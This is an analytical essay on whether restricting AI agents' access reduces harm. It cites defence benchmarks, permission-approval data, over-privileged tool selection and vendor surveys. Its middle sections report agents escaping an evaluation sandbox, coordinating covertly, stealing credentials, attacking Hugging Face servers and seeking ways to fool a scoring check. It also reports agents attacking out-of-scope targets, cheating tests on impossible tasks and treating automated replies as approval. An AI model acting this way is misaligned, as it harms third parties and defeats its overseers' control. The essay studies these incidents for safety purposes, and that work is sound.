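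| Tool-layer checks, such as lists of permitted actions, narrower credentials and caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Approval by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Without a defence, the same models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions. The rows cover different replications, so small differences between them mean little.

How well instructions worked depended on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which follow untrusted text more readily than the others, accounted for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions. A limit outside the model should make the choice of model matter less, and with tool-layer checks, all five models did harm in 2% to 5% of sessions. Once the attacks adapted, however, the rates again varied widely between models, from 10% to 43%.

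The checks that failed had recognised an action by its form, and the adapted attacks carried out the same action in another form. A read-only account has no permission to delete, whatever form the command takes. The 28% therefore doesn't measure how often narrower credentials fail, which Wang, Alam and colleagues don't report separately.

In one of their replications, a tool changed after the user had approved it. The replication compared two versions of a limit that an operator could have described as "approved tools only", and the details made a large difference. When the approval applied to the tool's name, agents did harm in 15 of 16 sessions. When it applied to a hash of the tool's description (a short code that changes if the text does), and the software compared the hash at every call, agents did harm in none of 16.

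The two zeros in the table are less certain than they look. Each model ran three times on each set-up, so the 135 sessions with a simulated user cover only nine defended set-ups, and the 141 with data-flow tracking cover few more. The simulated user also approved only what the task called for and never grew tired, so its result is best read as an upper limit on how well human approval can work.

### What the limits cost

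GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a defence, but only 7 of 27 (26%) when it had to get the simulated user's approval. Wang, Alam and colleagues think that either the agent got stuck waiting for confirmation or the user declined a step that the task required. The agent completed a larger share of tasks with other defences: 57 of 120 (48%) with tool-layer checks and 18 of 27 (67%) with data-flow tracking.

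The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with approval than without a defence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 22 of 27 (81%) with approval and 134 of 234 (57%) without a defence. It is more likely that the 27 sessions come from a different and perhaps easier set of replications than that approval made the model better at its work. If so, approval may have lowered GPT-5.6-luna's completion rate by more than the observed drop from 40% to 26%.

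These figures also leave out the approver's time. If a careful decision takes 20 seconds, 100 a day take 33 minutes. Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, estimates that its permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who let software make these decisions submit about 25% more code changes than those who don't. Customers chose their own setting, so some of that difference may exist because more productive teams chose automation.

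### Why limits loosen

Limits take work to set up and keep current. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new function, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Limiting access to the customer database takes less work, but it is still much slower than giving the agent a broad account once, because an engineer has to work out which tables and operations each new task involves.

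Researchers have built tools meant to reduce this effort. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes two: Progent, which checks every tool call against written rules, and MiniScope, which derives the permissions automatically. The paper also cites a study in which leading models worked out what permissions a task required. They left out permissions that the task needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive. Making the models stricter would fix only the excess permissions, and it would probably make them leave out more of the permissions the task needed.

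Zabolotnii adds that a correct set of permissions can still allow a wrong action. In the database example, the agent may have permission to delete closed accounts and be working from last week's list of them. If a customer reopened an account this morning, the agent would be making a mistake by deleting it, even though its permissions allow the deletion.

Human approval also becomes a looser limit because people stop reading the prompts. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared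 early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing these prompts with its own product. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted much the same thing, and even early on, before much fatigue could set in, about five in six dangerous commands got through.

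Asking for approval less often may help. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some presumably reject a plan because they want different code, not because it is dangerous, but they are at least reading it. That supports asking the database engineer about 500 deletions in one batch instead of one at a time.

Anthropic has gone further with auto mode, which hands most approvals to a second model. This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous or unauthorised. In the experiment, it stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers would have caught only six of those it missed. It missed a larger share, 17%, of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped at Anthropic. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the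 danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

Zabolotnii objects to giving a trained model this role. He would treat its judgement as evidence but never as permission, because if a model can authorise an action, nothing stops the action when the model is wrong. Anthropic concedes part of this and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The disagreement matters less if the account also has narrow permissions. If the classifier wrongly allows "delete all customers", the damage is limited when the account can delete only 20 an hour.

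Many users have removed the narrow permissions as well. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is essentially equivalent. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

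### Delegating more as models improve

Critics of the scope-first approach expect people to give better models more access. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers the most detailed evidence on this, drawn from millions of interactions with Anthropic's models. Among Anthropic's employees, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

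Among users in general, the longest 0.1% of stretches of unattended work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic infers that capability can't be the only cause, because the growth was smooth and didn't jump when a new model came out. It suggests that people also came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work.

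The inference is reasonable, but smooth growth doesn't rule out a large role for capability. Users need weeks to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden improvement could produce a gradual rise in delegation. The longest stretches also shortened somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, which shows how much the figure depends on who uses the product.

People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be sensible for most coding, where a person can undo a bad edit. It would not have prevented the deletion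 at PocketOS, which finished before anyone could step in.

Harder work also gets less supervision. On the simplest tasks, 87% of tool calls by Anthropic's business customers had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. One reason is that approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds. Greater capability therefore leads directly to wider scope, because people give more capable models longer jobs and are less willing to approve each step of them.

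Anthropic's figures are more reassuring, with about 80% of tool calls coming from agents with at least one apparent safeguard and only 0.8% of calls looking irreversible. But in a sample of 998,481 calls, 0.8% is about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions. Both percentages are rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic can't see what its customers' systems do with the output.

Six months after publishing these measurements, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team users of Claude Code, and in October 2026 it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It argued, among other things, that the change would make it more practical to leave models built for long-running work running for hours. Anthropic therefore widened its agents' scope partly because they had become more capable, and it did so even for users who had never chosen a setting.

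### Agents that choose more access than they need

Unneeded permissions would matter less if agents didn't use them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios to test whether agents do. Each scenario had six tools that could all complete the task, three of them standard and three with more power than the task required. In one scenario, an agent has to record an employee's new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which validates the change and notifies people, or overwrite the employee database directly.

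The standard tools at first returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted the scenarios in which an agent used a more powerful tool within five turns while it still had a standard one to try. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rates they highlight were 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, both small models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

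The small models did worst, which suggests that capability may help, but size is not a reliable protection. Qwen3.5-397B, with about 50 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, still chose excessive power in 27% to 40% of scenarios, depending on the field. Yang and colleagues suggest that training in tool use and safety may matter as well as general ability, but their comparison can't separate these factors.

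Errors made the behaviour much more common. GPT-5.2 picked a powerful tool straight away in only five scenarios, but it did so in 13 more after one standard tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. Real systems often produce temporary errors, so an agent that behaves well in a demonstration may pick a more powerful tool in real use when a server is slow. The PocketOS deletion also began with an error.

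One remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the scenarios on eight models and added a note to each tool's description, giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The notes reduced the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. Notes of the same form about response times didn't, so the reduction came from the information about power.

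On most models, however, the notes mainly delayed the escalation until the agent had tried every standard tool once. Each standard tool would have worked on a second attempt, but Yang and colleagues' measure doesn't count these late escalations, so it understates how often agents use power they don't need. When Parkinson and colleagues combined the notes with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool, the best result was an agent completing 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. They regard the notes as an easy addition to enforced limits, not a replacement. An engineer who can remove the direct route to the database should do that first.

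Anthropic describes a similar real case. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the change. Without that check, an agent with the power to grant permissions would have created another account with more access than it needed.

### What the surveys of companies add

Three surveys give a rough picture of how companies set permissions. Firms that sell related security products paid for at least two of them.

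Cequence Security commissioned the research firm Enterprise Management Associates to survey 202 IT and security leaders. According to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. Of those, 29.2% reported a measurable effect such as exposed data or lost money, which comes to about 19% of the whole sample. Nearly half (48.5%) were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set agents up with least privilege, so at least some of that confidence must be misplaced.

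Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a survey of 1,100 decision-makers, most of whom agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only about a quarter named defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. One reason, according to Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara, is that companies plan to tighten access once they understand a new agent, "but that day rarely comes". The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor, but Nandakumara is the only expert it quotes, and Illumio sells software for containing breaches. In the same survey, 70% said that AI now takes actions for which they would have required human approval a year earlier.

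The most direct support for limiting scope first is a survey commissioned by Teleport (2026), which sells access-management software. Eleven Market Research interviewed 205 infrastructure and security leaders for it in December 2025. Of the organisations whose AI systems had excessive permissions, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to what each task required, a 4.5-fold difference. Teleport says that access predicted incidents better than the AI's sophistication did.

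This correlation comes from a vendor and rests on few cases. Across the whole sample, 59% reported or strongly suspected an incident. If the two groups make up that sample, only about 60 organisations had narrow access, and the 17% represents about ten of them. The gap between 76% and 17% is still unlikely to be due to chance, but something other than access could explain it. Organisations that use AI heavily probably give it more permissions and also have more occasions for something to go wrong.

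A company's answers may also depend on whether it has had an incident. A company that has lost data knows that its agent had too much access, but one that has had no incidents may mistakenly report that its permissions are tight. The Cequence figures suggest that this mistake is common. A company with hundreds of agents could produce much stronger evidence by narrowing the access of a randomly chosen half and comparing incidents per task between the two groups.

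## When a capable agent gets past the limits set for it

The surveys treat an agent's access as whatever the company gave it. One argument against limiting scope first is that a capable agent can give itself more access, so a limit works only to the extent that the agent can't widen it.

To show that capable agents get past the limits set for them, critics need a case in which an operator had closed the routes it knew about and an agent opened another. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented candidate.

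### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing such work.

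OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how OpenAI meant to isolate the agents. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI controlled the sandbox's network connection separately from the sandbox. The agents had no direct access to the internet and were not supposed to communicate with each other. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package server that many sandboxes shared and that could reach the internet.

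The package server failed several times. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes on it for one another, which required no hacking because they shared a login. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights through a second, previously unknown flaw. They then used the server so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known routes and resumed the tests on 7 July.

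The next day, agents found another previously unknown flaw and got back on the internet. They also set up a new message board on the server. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents exploited further flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, ran commands on 41 of its production servers, and took four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

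OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Many joined even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

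Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had concluded from ExploitGym's published paper that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained each flag. They went to Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how to fool that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

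OpenAI learned of the attack late. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without naming OpenAI as the source. OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, when agents were taking over part of its research network, and connected the two events the next day.

The outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), one of those agents had taken part in the hack. The approximate number of agents on the board is probably more reliable than any account of their motives, because such an account depends on how the software classified thousands of pages of reasoning.

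### What the "highly capable" model contributed

The incident supports the critics' argument. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another within a day or so of the restart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to "a highly capable, internal-only research model". A model that couldn't find new flaws in professional software would presumably have stayed in its sandbox, whatever it was inclined to do.

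OpenAI has described the internal model by its disposition as well as calling it "highly capable". The company says the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that ran in the same tests and played a smaller part in the break-in. Unlike Sol, the internal model had been trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Wijk and colleagues call it the "highly-persistent internal model", a term they took from OpenAI.

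OpenAI's training had also rewarded working around limits. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, using an interface with no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model.

The number of agents also mattered. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long running time. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. The number of copies is part of scope, but here it also increased what the agents could accomplish.

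Sharing also reduced the skill each agent needed. After the internal model's agents had found a way to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the attack. On 19 July, agents running on a third model regained administrator rights on OpenAI's package server by using material that earlier agents had left behind. Once one very capable agent has found a way past a boundary, much weaker agents may get past it too, so an operator can't judge whether the boundary will hold by the ability of the average agent behind it.

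### Other agents that left their tests

Three more incidents from 2026 look similar but give the counterargument less support.

During Anthropic's security tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) traces this to a misconfiguration that left an outside company's test environment connected to the open internet. According to Bouke, the simulated target coincided with a real system in two of the three cases. In the third, the target had expired, and the model ended its attack after identifying the computer it had entered as unrelated to its challenge. Because the test environment was already connected to the internet, none of the models had to break out of it to reach a real organisation.

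The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. In 10 of 122 runs of security challenges across several models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, and had told them which networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. AISI said that the attempts failed and, to the best of its knowledge, caused no harm (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agents exceeded their authorised scope, but their effective scope had included the internet from the start.

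In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to Help Net Security. Bouke dates the break-in to 18 June and says OpenAI detected it on 11 August, 54 days later. The facts are less settled than Albanese's confirmation suggests, since one article Bouke cites, from the news site The Record, is headlined "Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal".

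### Three models in one simulation

None of these incidents provides a controlled comparison between a more capable model and a less capable one. AISI came closer in a test published on 28 September 2026. It gave three OpenAI models a security task inside a simulation and recorded whether they attacked out-of-scope targets. GPT-6 Astra, the newest, completed an unrequested attack on such targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5.

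Both percentages would fit 48 runs per model, with Astra completing 14 attacks and Sol three. If that guess is right, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less certain whether the models had identical access. All three ran in AISI's simulations, but Help Net Security doesn't report whether they had the same tools, instructions and time. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed its attack. That could have made the permitted routes look hopeless. If the other models received a different summary or none, the set-up would explain some of the gap.

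Even with identical access, the gap could reflect ability, disposition or both. An agent completes an attack only if it starts one and is able to finish it, and these two conditions correspond to the two factors in e = a × b.

There is good evidence that models differ greatly in their ability to get past limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI told the models to break in, so their willingness to overstep hardly mattered. The target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models started with a connection to the network but no credentials for the systems they had to take over. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

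This supports the counterargument better than the 29.2% figure does, because it largely removes disposition from the comparison. Getting through was also cheap, with GPT-6.2 Astra's median run costing $168 and taking 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. But no security staff were watching the network, and AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also loosened the boundary by giving the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the design, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

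The evidence on disposition is mixed. In the earlier simulation, Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then reworded the task to allow only a list of local systems, but Astra still attacked targets on the simulated internet in a few runs. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity in general more often than the older models, which suggests that it tried more often as well as succeeding more often.

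On OpenAI's own test, the order is reversed. OpenAI measured how often a model given a difficult or impossible task went beyond its authorised target, and reports a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. If Astra were simply more inclined to overstep, it should have done worse on this test too. But OpenAI sells Astra, and it built the test after the Hugging Face incident, when it was also training its models against the behaviour seen there. Astra may have learned to behave well in that kind of situation but not in the kind AISI tested.

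AISI warns that tests based on past incidents can miss failures no earlier model has shown, and that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised signs of a simulation. Ability probably explains a good part of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3%, but nobody can measure how much without knowing how many attacks each model started and failed to finish.

### Whether the limits were closed to begin with

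People who would limit scope first can reply that most of these agents never had to get past a working limit. Bouke's audit of 22 incidents from 2025 and 2026 supports them. In 19, the agent had open network access from an environment that was meant to be isolated, and Bouke also records a reported misconfiguration for six of those 19. AISI conceded that its design choices and configurations had enabled the behaviour in its July runs "to some degree", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. An open connection can be closed without making the model less capable.

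The 19 incidents include the one at Hugging Face, however, where OpenAI had blocked direct internet access and the agents forced their way out through the package server. Bouke's category covers any agent that could reach the open network, whether an operator had left the connection open or the agent had opened it. The audit therefore isn't enough to tell how many of the 19 incidents an ordinary, careful configuration would have prevented.

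It also provides little evidence about deployed systems. Only one of the 22 incidents, the deletion of a production database in July 2025 (evidently the Replit case), happened in deployment. The others happened in evaluations, internal tests and training, where escapes are more likely than in an ordinary office because developers often remove safeguards and set unusually hard tasks. However, an office agent usually already has internet access and a real password.

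Even the Hugging Face breach gives strong support to limiting scope first. A team at OpenAI noticed the message board and some disallowed internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym run, but they advised that it didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

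Combs's article in The National, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reports an angrier version of the reply. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's first announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing". Its title said that OpenAI and Hugging Face "partner" to address the incident (OpenAI, 2026). Gebru objected that blame had been "redirected to 'model capabilities'" and to supposedly rogue models, and away from what OpenAI had done. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product eats through its container, and said that nobody would marvel at the chemical.

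Gebru is right that OpenAI is responsible, because it chose the test, switched off the filters and kept going after warnings. The details of those warnings, which OpenAI published after she wrote in July, strengthen her case. But OpenAI's responsibility for the break-in doesn't rule out the model's capability as one of the causes. The same is true in Chaudhry's comparison, where a weaker chemical would have stayed in the container.

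The unknown flaw is the best evidence against the claim that capability was only an excuse. No setting could have blocked a route that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew existed. With the same server, shared login and missing monitors, a model unable to find new flaws might have left notes for other agents, but it would have found it much harder to reach Hugging Face.

OpenAI didn't know about the particular flaw, but by July the company had ample evidence that agents could get out through the package server. It repaired the server and put it back into use, although the managers in charge of the repair apparently didn't understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI removed the server from the test environment only after the break-in. An operator can remove a server without knowing of any flaw in it, but must then find another way to supply software. Removing a connection protects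 against capable agents much better than guarding it does, but few useful agents can work with no connections.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers, told Axios that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants common standards for making models that aren't motivated to cheat, which means working on their disposition rather than holding down their capability. OpenAI's response combined all three approaches: tighter isolation and monitoring, training against the behaviour, and a temporary pause in some training of new models.

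### Agents that keep trying when a task is impossible

Many of the Hugging Face agents could not do their work inside their sandboxes, so they had more to gain from leaving. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers had not meant to include impossible tasks, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a given weakness can be used for an attack.

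The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. From these figures, Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a solved one. If the agents discussed 100 tasks, for example, 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks (47%) and seven of the 700 solved ones (1%) would have appeared there. The ratio is the same however many tasks the agents discussed.

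The ratio doesn't mean that an agent was 47 times as likely to overstep at each attempt, because an agent with an unsolvable task works on it for longer and so has more chances to find the board. Tasks that no model has solved may be harder in other ways too. Discussing a task on the board also isn't the same as attacking Hugging Face, although both were outside the agents' authorised scope.

Greater capability can make an agent less or more likely to get past its limits, depending on the task. A better model would solve some of the 198 tasks and have no reason to look outside those limits. When a task is impossible, greater ability doesn't help the agent finish and only gives it more ways to get around the limits.

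Use of the board also rose with reasoning effort, up to budgets far larger than OpenAI offers in any commercial product. A larger budget makes an agent more capable, gives it more attempts and lets it persist for longer, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Xu and Wu's 840 runs of office work showed no such rise. Bouke attributes this partly to software that blocked the forbidden tools, but also says the study recorded attempted calls, which blocking would not hide. The more likely reason is that the agents could finish their work without those tools. Bouke does note, as one sign of the same tendency, that the agents probed the rules more often at maximum effort.

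Agents often continue when they should stop. Bouke cites the FeasiGen benchmark, which removes a tool that a task needs and records whether the agent continues anyway. Nine models continued in 23.5% to 73.9% of 1,036 impossible tasks. Among the 22 incidents, Bouke found 13 in which the reports describe an agent that continued instead of stopping or asking for help, and six in which the task was impossible within the agent's scope. The count of six is uncertain. Another reader classified the same incidents without seeing the first answers, and the two agreed on whether the task was possible in only 55% of cases. Most disagreements arose because one of them thought a report too vague to tell.

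An agent may cheat much less if it can hand a task back. ImpossibleBench, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, consists of programming tasks whose tests contradict their written instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Bouke reports that GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of these tasks, but on 9% when it could flag a task for a human. Hiding the tests from the model brought cheating close to zero.

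Hiding the tests limits scope, and it worked slightly better than letting agents flag a task for help. But a programmer usually wants an agent to see the tests so it can check its own work. The option to flag a task takes away nothing the agent needs, though somebody has to answer the flags. Bouke notes two possible explanations for the fall from 54% to 9%. The agents may have stopped at the point where they would otherwise have cheated, or the option to flag may have changed how they approached the task from the start.

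In the worked example of an impossible task, an agent with a 2% chance of stopping safely at each attempt has a 3.1% chance of an escape over 50 attempts. Raising the chance of a safe stop to 10% cuts the chance of an escape to about 1%, with no change to the agent's access or skill. Making safe stops more likely would also help deployed agents, which face a similar situation whenever a server is down or, as at PocketOS, a credential doesn't match.

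OpenAI now rewards its models in training for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. It also reports that the prompts and supporting software in its commercial products can reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. That figure comes from the company's own experiments, which it calls preliminary.

An agent willing to stop also needs a working way to stop. In a test in January 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort an impossible task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. Bouke lists the run among the incidents in which an agent affected something outside its authorised scope.

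## What a more capable system can do with the same narrow access

Critics of the scope-first view also claim that a more capable system can do more harm without breaking any limit. This claim would still apply even if an operator closed every route out of a sandbox and its agents always stopped when they should. The cleanest way to test it is to keep the access fixed and change the model.

### The same network, different models

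AISI has done something close to this with The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. According to The Decoder, an agent starts without credentials and has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move through the network to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. It tells the models to attack, so the whole network is within their authorised scope.

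In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. Both could use up to 100 million tokens (chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do. The model's name had not changed, so an operator who reviews permissions only when a new model comes out could miss an improvement of this size.

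The increase from 16 steps to 22 can understate the added risk, because an agent reaches the database only by finishing all 32. In a simplified model where an agent has the same chance of passing each step and can't retry, an agent with a 95% chance per step finishes 19% of the time, and one with a 99% chance finishes 72% of the time. A small gain at each step can therefore turn an attack that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Extra barriers also help less against the better agent. Doubling the chain to 64 steps would cut the weaker agent's chance of finishing to about 4%, but the stronger one's only to 53%.

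A test range is much easier to attack than a real deployment. The Last Ones contains known weaknesses and has no defenders, and the test doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. An office agent also doesn't normally have instructions to attack its employer, so a malicious user or a prompt injection would have to supply them.

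Part of this objection doesn't apply to Zero Energy, the hardened network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into, because AISI planted no way in. AISI had expected that no public model would break in during 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But the network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and, according to Help Net Security, ran software that lacked recent patches.

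The lack of a security team could matter a great deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short exercises. Astra succeeded in 100% of the exercises on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for Sol, but in only 52% of those on avoiding detection, about the same as Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI describes Zero Energy as hardened too, so the two groups evidently use different standards. If models really have stopped getting better at avoiding detection, monitoring should hold up better against new models than measures meant to keep them out. Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable but warns that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

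### Persuasion through text alone

Even a chatbot with no tools can cause harm if a person acts on what it writes, and researchers have measured this most thoroughly for persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. The human persuaders received bonuses for doing well, and the debaters also had paid time to prepare. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

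| Human persuaders | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

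The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation would therefore do little for a campaign that needs people to hold an opinion for a year, but fading matters less to a fraudster who needs only one payment. However, the participants were paid volunteers who gave a stranger about 14 minutes of attention, and the most they could give away was £1.

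The study compares AI systems with people rather than with weaker AI systems, so it shows how persuasive AI can be through text but not how fast its persuasiveness grows with capability. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review which found that earlier AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average.

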